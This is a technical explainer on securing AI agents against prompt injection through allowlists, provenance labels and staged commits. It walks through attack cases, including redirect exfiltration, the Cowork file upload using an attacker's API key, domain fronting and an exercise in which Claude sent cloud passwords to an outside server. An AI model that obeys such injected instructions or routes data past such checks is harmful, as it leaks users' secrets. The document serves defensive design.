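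Administrators know the organisation's limits, but they usually grant permissions by role. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), this is because they can't reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out permissions for that task alone. Administrators' grants also tend to accumulate. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes regular audits that suggest removing unused permissions and send frequently requested ones to the owner for review. The owner still has to decide, because an agent may frequently need a permission that isn't safe for it to hold all the time.

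Users know what they want done now, but their requests can leave out a lot, as in "pay the bill like last month." They can also approve an expansion without understanding it. In the shop's case, the user is a customer, who shouldn't set the limits on refunds.

Models can write rules for every task at little cost, which no person could do, but their errors are well documented. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested Claude on 372 plain-language statements about who may do what, none written for agents. With a single prompt, Claude wrote fully correct rules for 15.3% of them. A pipeline that split up each statement, checked the parts and tested the resulting code raised this to 50.3%. Rules counted as correct if they passed automated checks, which may miss cases where Claude misread the statement.

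In most of the single-prompt failures, the model wrote no rules at all. Under default denial, these failures block legitimate work but don't allow any extra actions. For the 77 statements where both methods produced rules, the rates were much closer, at 74.0% and 90.9%. The dangerous errors were dropped conditions. In three of five cases, the single prompt left out the condition that people may act only on their own records. In the shop, the same mistake would turn "refund the customer's own order" into "refund any order".

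Yu and colleagues found errors of both kinds when a model turned service policies into rules. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. In a telecom policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Simple code caught the first error by comparing the rule with the list of tools. The researchers caught the second by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

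Replaying legitimate work shows only what the rules block, so missing rules are harder to find this way. In the retail tests, the compiled rules reduced the share of changes that broke policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two clauses that the model had never turned into rules, and one of those clauses limits where a refund may go.

*ActGov* (2026) gives the model that drafts its rules evidence from legitimate runs, which reveal rules that are too strict, and from successful attacks, which reveal missing rules. It deploys a new set of rules only if a solver confirms that the set preserves certain security properties. Someone still has to state those properties correctly, and a proof about permissions doesn't show that the agent can still do its job. *Conflux* suggests describing the task and limiting how much legitimate work the rules may block.

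The shop has few tools and only four limits on refunds, so a person can write the rules and test them on last month's emails. If the shop also wants rules tailored to each email, it can let a model draft them and accept only those that narrow the manager's policy. A customer who hides instructions in an email could then make the agent refuse a refund that it should have paid, but couldn't raise the €80 limit.

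## Write allowlists

The manager's four rules limit how much money the shop's agent can refund, but they don't restrict where it can send things. A write allowlist is a list of the destinations an agent may write or send to, such as email recipients, bank accounts, websites and file paths. Ordinary code refuses all others. An allowlist is one kind of rule in a commit policy, but it is harder to enforce than a limit on amounts because one destination can have several names.

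Let *x* be the destination as the model writes it, and *r*(*x*) the place where the data would actually arrive. With a list *L*, the code should allow the call only if

*r*(*x*) is in *L*.

A person's name can resolve to an unexpected address, a link can redirect to another site, and a folder can point to a different folder. Code that checks the allowlist for *x* instead of *r*(*x*), the destination *x* resolves to, may therefore approve a call that sends data to a destination not on the list.

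### Why the list names what is permitted

The shop could instead keep a blocklist of addresses that fraudsters have used, but an attacker can open a new email account in minutes. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers more generally to base access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle they credit to E. Glaser.

The reason to use an allowlist is the same as for default denial in a commit policy. If an employee forgets to add a courier to the allowlist, the agent's email to the courier fails and somebody soon notices, but if a fraudster is missing from a blocklist, the shop may not notice until the agent has sent them the data.

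This argument covers only entries missing from the allowlist. An entry that permits too much doesn't cause complaints, so maintainers have to look for such entries.

### Recipients and accounts

The recipient field of an email can hold both a name and an address, as in `"Accounts department" <log@audit.example>`. The mail system delivers to the address, and the name can be anything, so the code has to check the address against the allowlist. If the model supplies only a name, such as "John Doe", the software may look it up in an address book, and the code then has to check the address that the lookup returns.

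The code also has to compare the whole address. A rule that accepts any address containing `shop.example` would accept `refunds@shop.example.audit.example`, which belongs to whoever owns `audit.example`. The code has to check anyone copied on the message too. A mailing list is one address that delivers to many people, so approving it means trusting whoever controls its membership.

The sender of an email can set a separate address for replies, and mail programs normally use it. An agent that replies may therefore write to someone who has never dealt with the shop. For payments, the equivalent of the address is the account number, because the bank credits that account whatever the payee is called.

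These are reasons to put the check in the software that sends the message or payment, after it has worked out the final recipient. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that one way to limit an agent that reads strangers' emails is to let it send only to approved recipients. It cautions that such limits can make the agent less useful.

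### Network destinations

A web request can carry private data in its address, so even fetching a page counts as sending. The obvious check compares the site's host name with the list. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how redirects can defeat it:

1. The agent requests a page on an approved site, with an address that includes a customer's phone number.
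2. The code finds the site on the list and lets the request through.
3. The approved site answers with a redirect to the attacker's site, and the new address repeats the phone number.
4. The software follows the redirect automatically.

To prevent this, the software has to treat every redirect as a new request and check it before following it.

An allowed host name can still lead to an address that should be blocked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a proxy that relays network traffic and checks each host name against the allowlist. The proxy then looks up the name's numerical address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain internal services. According to Anthropic, earlier versions connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

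The proxy also relies on the hostname the connecting program supplies, and by default it can't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might exploit this through domain fronting, in which it names an approved host openly and requests a different one inside the encrypted connection. An operator who needs a stronger check can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

OpenAI approves exact addresses instead of whole sites. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public, and ChatGPT automatically loads only those. An address containing a user's phone number is unlikely to be among them. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI also applies this mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, to navigation in its Atlas browser.

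The method greatly reduces what one request can reveal, though not to zero. In principle, an attacker could publish 1,000 pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and use an injection to control which one the agent opens. Each choice would reveal up to log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

### File paths

Suppose the shop lets its agent save draft replies in the folder `/shop/drafts`. Code that only checks whether a path begins with those characters would wrongly accept all of these:

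- `/shop/drafts-archive/march.txt`, which is in a different folder with a similar name;
- `/shop/drafts/../settings/limits.txt`, because `..` means "go up one folder";
- `/shop/drafts/today/limits.txt`, if `today` is a symbolic link, an entry in the file system that points to another location.

The code has to resolve a path to its real location before checking it against the allowlist, because a symbolic link inside an approved folder can lead outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the same advice about symbolic links.

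Even then, another program could replace a directory with a link after the check but before the software opens the file. The developers of the Go programming language warn about this gap, and in version 1.24 they added `os.Root`, which represents one directory and opens files in a way that resists this attack. Alternatively, the operating system can enforce the limit on the running program, checking every attempt to write in the same way.

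A list of paths can also restrict the kinds of writes an agent can make. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can have read-only access to a folder, read-write access, or read-write access without permission to delete.

### Keeping the list out of the agent's reach

An agent's allowlist is often a file. If the agent can write to that file, a single permitted write can add any destination to the list. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wrote that finding out whether a user can open a file means also asking whether the user can change the file's permissions, and whether the user can change who may change them.

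Other files can have the same effect. A shell startup file contains commands that run whenever someone opens a terminal, usually without the agent's restrictions. An injected instruction could make the agent add a malicious command to that file.

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code therefore blocks shell commands from writing to its settings files, shell startup files and several other files it loads instructions or code from, even in folders the agent can otherwise write to. No allow rule can exempt these files. The user can lift the protection only by turning off all the sandbox's file restrictions. On Linux, if a protected file doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs, so that the command can't create one.

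An attacker can also supply an agent's configuration along with the files it works on. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three such flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic. In the simplest, a developer downloads a stranger's project to review it, and the project's settings file contains a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read this file before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the command ran regardless of the answer. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the answer first.

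### When an approved site hosts strangers' accounts

Many sites let anyone open an account, so approving the site doesn't settle who receives the data. Write *R*(*d*) for the set of people who could receive data sent to domain *d*. A list of *n* domains limits the recipients to

*R*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *R*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *R*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub>).

For the shop's own server, *R*(*d*) contains only the shop. For a code-hosting site such as github.com, it contains anyone who signs up, including an attacker, so one such entry makes the whole allowlist equally permissive. An entry covering every address at a public email provider would have the same flaw.

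Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, drew attention in January to an attack of this kind that the company PromptArmor had found. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, and a proxy limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service. The attack went like this:

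1. The user's shared folder contains a malicious file, with hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads the other files in the folder.
3. It uploads them to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees an approved domain and lets the upload through.
5. The attacker collects the files from that account.

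Every check worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects the attacker's key. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

The fix changed the entry from "this domain" to "this domain, using this account". Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the domain offers. The same fix is harder for other companies' sites, because the operator needs a proxy that can read the traffic and must know which accounts to allow on each site.

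Restricting the type of request helps less. A screenshot in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that developers can choose which domains and HTTP methods Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may use. Allowing only GET, the method that retrieves pages, would block ordinary uploads, but the agent could still send data in the address of a page it requests.

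### Three products

#### Chrome

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent that works across sites can carry the data itself, since the user may be logged in to all of them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's answer. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant and sorts them into a read-only set *R*, whose content the model may see, and a read-writable set *W*, where it may also click and type. Data can then move from site *a* to site *b* only if

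*a* is in *R* ∪ *W* and *b* is in *W*.

Suppose a user asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to a grocery order. The recipe site belongs in *R* and the grocer's site in *W*. An instruction hidden in the recipe could put the wrong items in the basket, but it couldn't make the agent open the user's bank website. Chrome also limits model-written URLs to known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

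When the agent proposes a new site, a separate model judges whether it is relevant. This model doesn't see web content, so an injection on a page can't reach it directly, but the model can still make mistakes. Google's first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set. In August, Berschadski (2026) confirmed in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites, but did not mention a separate read-only set.

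The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests from early 2026 in which the separation between sites in several browsers was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The researchers stole data across sites in ChatGPT Atlas. In Chrome with Gemini, they observed the preconditions for the same theft if an injection succeeded. Google may have changed Chrome since then.

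#### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, the user can approve it for the session or permanently. An administrator can also set a strict list that blocks all other domains without prompting the user.

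In the agent's automatic mode, Claude names the sites a command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, those sites are open to that one command until it ends.

Anthropic documents a large gap in the sandbox's coverage. The sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's own tools for editing files and fetching pages, which follow separate permission rules. Commands can also read most of the computer by default, including files that hold passwords, so the network list may be all that stops a command from sending those passwords out. Users can block access to these files or, for some credentials, give the command a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to chosen sites.

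#### ChatGPT

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. It removes most of the destinations ChatGPT could send data to, instead of deciding which are safe. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads.

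Connected apps are the main exception. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks write actions that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps and actions stay available, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the effect of each write. It rates a write in a trusted app as medium risk if only trusted people can see the result, and as high risk if the administrator can't rule out that an attacker would see it. This test addresses the problem of shared sites because it depends on who can see the write, not on the domain.

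OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. An instruction in a stored page can still distort ChatGPT's answer, and the setting doesn't apply to Codex's network access. Users of personal accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

### Who counts as a legitimate new recipient

A fixed list blocks every new recipient until someone with authority adds it. That suits an agent that deals with three couriers and a bank, but it would be tiresome for someone who uses a personal assistant to write to new people every week. OpenAI also points out that people who see frequent warnings can start clicking through them without thinking.

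The user's contacts make a more flexible allowlist, because the list grows as the user meets people. A stranger's address still needs the user's approval the first time. But some mail programs add anyone the user has written to as a contact, so an attacker may get onto the list by sending a harmless question and receiving a reply. The agent also must not be able to add contacts itself.

Software can instead build the list from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. If the user asks the agent to send the agenda to `anna@firm.example`, the agent can email that address immediately, even if Anna is a new contact, but can't email anyone else during this task. This is often the best of the three methods, but it fails when the request doesn't name a destination, as with the bill payments where attacks got past Progent.

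Building the allowlist from the user's request also fails when an attacker wrote the request. In a February 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and asked for help running it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An allowlist built from that prompt would have included the attacker's server. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as a block on the outgoing network request, could have stopped the theft.

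A developer can combine the two kinds of list and allow only destinations in

*L*<sub>fixed</sub> ∩ *L*<sub>request</sub>.

A malicious request could then reach only places that an administrator had already approved. But Anna would have to wait for the administrator again.

### The shop's replies

The refund agent's list can be much shorter because each ticket concerns one customer. When the server opens a ticket, it reads the email address stored on that customer's account. The shop's mail software then refuses to send email for that ticket, including copies, to any other address, and ignores the reply address in the incoming email.

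The tool `send_reply(order, template)` already prevents the model from naming a recipient. The check in the mail software still matters if that tool has a bug, or if a developer later adds a tool with a `to` argument. In either case, the check would reject the auditor's address from the hidden notice.

If a customer who has changed email provider asks for the reply at a new address, the agent can't send it there. The customer has to log in and update the account, or ask an employee who can confirm their identity to update it. The agent must have no tool for editing the address on the account, since that address is now the allowlist.

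The check doesn't protect other customers when the attacker is the person who bought the kettle. That person has a real account and address, so an email to that address containing other people's order records would pass. The agent can't send such an email because it can look up only the orders on this ticket and can't add free text.

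## Checking where a value came from

A tool call can have the right types, satisfy the commit policy and go to an approved recipient, but still contain a value that an attacker chose. In the calendar example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the plan fixes the recipient, the user's boss John Doe, but a hostile calendar entry can change the email's body. If a stranger sends an invitation titled "John, please approve invoice 881 before noon", John may receive that request in an email from an employee he trusts.

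The same paper has a longer case study of an email and calendar assistant, in which one sample request is to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, using the user's recent emails. If the sender is an attacker, a hidden instruction could make the assistant look up more sensitive information than the reply needs and encode it in invisible characters. The assistant would still make only its planned calls to read the email, search the inbox and reply. Having an isolated model write the reply doesn't solve this, because that model receives both the sensitive emails and the attacker's instruction.

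To stop such calls, code has to know where each value came from and who may see it.

### Labels and how they combine

A value's provenance is the record of which sources influenced it, which software can store as labels attached to the value. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these labels to agents. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1970s. If software computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

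writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced *z*, so *z* is trusted only if both inputs are. Only people who may read both inputs may read *z*. If Anna and John can read a calendar but only Anna can read a salary file, only Anna may read a text that draws on both.

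This rule would stop the attack on the email reply. If the assistant puts information from a confidential memo in the reply, the reply's label allows only the memo's permitted readers, and the attacker isn't one of them. Code checks the recipient against the label and refuses the call. Encoding the information in invisible characters doesn't help the attacker, because the code doesn't need to recognise the memo's contents in the text.

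Software can track which values go into a sum or a database query, but not which sentences influenced a language model's output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of everything in the model's input. Once an ordinary agent has read one stranger's calendar entry, every later tool call it proposes counts as untrusted, even if the entry had no effect on the call.

### CaMeL's program and interpreter

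CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by having a model write the whole program before any untrusted data arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him "Meeting at 3pm". It never sees the channel's messages.
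2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages in a variable and records their sources and permitted readers.
3. The program passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter carries the messages' labels over to the address.
4. Before the message goes out, a policy function receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

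Suppose an attacker has posted in the channel that Bob's address is now `bob@audit.example`. The quarantined model may return this value, which is a valid address. The program hasn't changed, so a defence that protected only the sequence of calls would let the message through. A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source blocks it.

An attacker can still influence a CaMeL program in limited ways. If a condition in the program depends on untrusted data, the attacker may control which branch runs, but each branch can contain only calls that the privileged model wrote.

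#### What CaMeL costs

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, and their results agree more on security than on utility. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL's released software stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 legitimate tasks. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also measured an attack success rate of zero. With Qwen3-max, utility fell from 66.3% without a defence to 43.1% with CaMeL. Both papers present competing systems, and differences in the models and adaptations may explain part of the gap in utility between the two tests.

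Planning in advance is difficult because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output to work out its format, but the privileged model has to know the format beforehand. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore added a description of the output format to every tool. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL still reduced utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

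CaMeL can also be slow. When Li and colleagues timed 200 AgentDojo cases, it took about 82 seconds per case, compared with about 6 for an undefended agent.

The difficulty grows when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because a plan written in advance has to allow for many more things that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo plans.

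#### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

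The test used no policies on the sources of arguments. Such a policy might not have helped, because the attacker's address reached the third agent as part of an apparently trusted request. To solve this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it passes to the next agent.

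They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. The mean attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with the new arrangement. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents had passed from one agent to another as instructions. These tests also had no source policies, so they measure the effect of separating instructions from data more than the effect of checking arguments.

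#### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so earlier calls may already have had effects. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, analyses the program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite model of its possible steps and marks which values come from untrusted sources. It then searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program.

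This can reject Bob's message before any tool runs. It may also reject safe programs, because the model of a loop includes more possible runs than the real program has. Rules that depend on actual values still need CaMeL's check when the tool is called.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. Code checks each call's labels against two basic rules:

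- A consequential call may run only if the choice of call and all its arguments are trusted.
- If a call would show data to a set of people *R*, it may run only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data.

The first rule alone still lets a user deliberately send private data to an outsider, since no untrusted text influenced the decision. The second prevents data from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to see it, but an attacker may still trigger a call. A developer can require both rules for calls that send information out.

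Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes an attack that would break both rules. A stranger opens an issue, which is a public request or bug report, in a company's public code repository and asks for information from a private one. A coding assistant that obeys would post the information as a comment. This would break the first rule because the stranger's text influenced the call, and the second because anyone can read the comment.

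Developers can also set different rules for different arguments. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body, so that the assistant can send John his employee's schedule. This rule would also let the false request about the invoice through. Requiring a trusted body would stop that request, but the assistant could no longer send any schedule that includes a stranger's invitation.

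#### Keeping untrusted text out of the model's input

FIDES hides untrusted tool results in named variables, as the dual LLM pattern does, because adding even one to the model's input would block most later actions. The model can query an isolated model about the hidden results. Results that wouldn't change the label of the model's input remain visible.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The isolated model first gives the main model a yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. Only one bit from the emails reaches the main model, and a policy can allow that much influence. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar.

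Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. An ordinary agent with label checks also stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks in three of the four environments:

| Legitimate tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
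| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, which a better model should do less often.

The security result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will target, so it has to guess more broadly. AgentDojo's code also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reviewed and excluded them. Across all the agents they tested, they excluded some attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions, and some messages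 that their policy allowed.

The labels also don't prevent someone from inferring information from the agent's choices. If an agent emails Bob only when a confidential file mentions a merger, Bob learns something from receiving the email, whatever it says. Costa and colleagues leave such leaks outside their guarantee because preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents.

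### Source checks on individual arguments

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, also keeps the ordinary agent loop, but it checks only the sources of arguments that matter for security. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and lists the calls the task needs. It assigns each argument one of three rules:

- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
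- The value must appear in the output of a particular tool during this session.
- The agent may choose the value freely.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the account listed in a specific bill, and a message from another source gives a different account. Both payments would use the same tool and amount, but code allows only the account that appears in the bill. This fills a gap in the model-written policies described earlier, which can't specify an account that the user hasn't mentioned. But if the attacker can alter the bill, the attacker's account comes from the expected source and may pass the check.

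On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while utility fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The defended agent took 1.6 times as long as an undefended one. When Li and colleagues switched off the checks on sensitive arguments, the attack success rate on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that checking the tool without checking its arguments isn't enough.

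In another test, the full set of checks allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one AgentDojo task in which the user's own request identifies the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Because the account had an approved source, a source check would not refuse it.

ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks in which the attacker spreads instructions over several records. With Qwen3-max, it lowered the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. When a task needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to add it. Attackers could make a harmful call look like a necessary step, and the separate model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

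### The refund agent's order numbers

Suppose a customer writes to the shop from a work address that matches no account. The server then can't issue any order handles for the ticket, and the only order number is in the text of the email. To help such customers, the shop lets its tools accept order numbers too, with a record of where each one came from. The commit policy gains a rule:

- If the number comes from the ticket's metadata, which the server filled in from a login or a verified address, code goes on to the manager's four refund limits.
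- If the number comes from the email's text, code refuses the call until the customer passes a further check.

The further check must use something an attacker can't write. For example, the server could send a standard message with a login link to the address on the order's account. If the customer logs in and confirms the request, the server adds the order to the ticket's metadata, and the next call can pass. Confirming that order 58213 exists isn't enough, because anyone can guess a number. Comparing the name in the email with the name on the order isn't enough either, because an attacker may know the customer's name.

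Without this check, a stranger who named another customer's order could make the agent refund or cancel it.

The code can check the model's order number by comparing it with the metadata. If they match, it doesn't matter that the same number also appears in the email, because both refer to the same order. The code can't rely on asking the model where it found the number, because an injection could make the model give the wrong answer.

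An order number from the metadata can still be the wrong one. If a customer has bought a kettle and a coffee grinder, the server has both order numbers, but the agent can learn which item is broken only from the email.

### When nearly everything is untrusted

Labels can spread until they block most useful work, as they did for the ordinary agent with label checks in the Slack environment. One remedy is to label each field separately. If a mail server has verified the sender's address, the agent can trust the address even though it can't trust the body.

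Developers can also make the labels less restrictive. Costa and colleagues mention estimating which parts of the input influenced a model's output, and marking a document as trusted after it passes an injection detector. They warn that relying on detectors or models this way can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fools the detector would get the injected text labeled as trusted.

Other tasks need the agent to act on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, the correct tool calls depended on what the tools returned. FIDES blocks many of the banking tasks by design, because they ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

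*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that helps an agent decide from authority to act. For example, a trusted directory can supply a recipient's address, but it can't authorise the agent to send that person more documents. The distinction helps when a user has already authorised the action and the agent only needs to fill in a detail.

The shop's agent needs more than that, because the email determines whether to issue a refund. Under FIDES's first rule, the agent could never issue one. The shop would have to add an exception that accepts an untrusted choice of handle, amount and reason from the short lists in its typed refund tool. The attacker could then choose among those calls, as before, so labels would add little protection to a normal refund. Labels would still be useful for order numbers from the email and for any free text the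 agent sends.

### Text that misleads its reader

A label also doesn't show whether a text is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attack in which the assistant emails a coworker asking them to ignore a security alert. If the coworker is allowed to read everything in the message, a rule about permitted readers would let it through. An attacker could also make an isolated model return an empty summary, and the user might think there was nothing to report.

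The software could use its labels to warn the reader. In the email to John, it could show the invoice request as a quotation and add the address of the stranger who sent the invitation. This would make the request less convincing, though John would have to notice the address. The shop employees who approve large refunds face the same risk when they read a false complaint.

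## Staging, approval and release

When the shop's refund policy returns `ask`, code must store the pending refund until an employee decides. Staging means preparing an action and holding it until a check is complete. The model can still propose any action, but only ordinary code can release it.

Staging also improves automated checks. Suppose the agent answers a complaint by sending the template "your refund is on its way" and then proposes the refund, which the policy denies because the order has already had one. Both decisions were reasonable when the code made them, but the customer now has a false promise. If the shop had held the reply until the agent finished, code could have compared it with the denied refund and dropped it. A check at the end can consider all the agent's calls together, instead of only those made so far. The shop can also cancel a staged email, which it couldn't recall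 after sending.

### Cordon's three phases

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply staging to an agent's whole task. They borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all:

1. Prepare: the agent works as usual, but Cordon keeps its changes to files in shadow state, a separate version of the files that only this task can see. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox and stay there.
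2. Validate: Cordon checks the pending changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together, using a record of which earlier results each change or message came from.
3. Commit or abort: if the check passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards the changes, cancels the messages and keeps a log.

Let *W* be the task's writes, *D* its deletions and *E* its outward actions. A task *T* may commit at time *t* only if

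valid(*T*, *C*<sub>*t*</sub>) and staged(*E*) and recoverable(*W*, *D*),

where *C*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at that time. The time matters because someone may withdraw a permission while the agent is working.

In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. It summarizes the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is normal for this job, but Cordon has recorded that the summary came from the logs and the message came from the summary. If the task isn't authorized to send information derived from a secret to that channel, the message stays in the outbox.

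Like the labels described earlier, this record lets Cordon stop the message even if the key is encoded or split up in the summary. But Cordon may also hold back a harmless message whose summary leaves the key out.

Shadow state helps with commands whose text reveals little about their effects. In one test case, a routine-looking helper command adds data to the settings for remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes a very large number of files. In both cases, Cordon runs the command in shadow state, inspects the changes, and discards them before they reach the real files.

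Staging is less suitable when the agent needs an action's result to continue. If an agent books a courier and then emails the customer the tracking number, the number doesn't exist until the booking is released. Sometimes code can insert the number into the email at release. Cordon also can't stage effects that it can't observe, such as those of an unsupported plugin.

### What Cordon's tests measured

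Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows in which an agent does something harmful over several steps. They created these by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. For comparison with Cordon, they built adapters modelled on the existing defences.

| | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
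| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours Cordon because its developers designed both the workflows and the adapters, and they chose risks that become visible only across several steps. Each workflow also tests one kind of defence alone, whereas a real product may combine several. The workflows are fixed, so we can't infer how Cordon would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

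The developers tested rollback separately in 15 trials of tasks that had gone wrong. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the work could resume in every trial. A Git restore left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the work could not resume in any trial.

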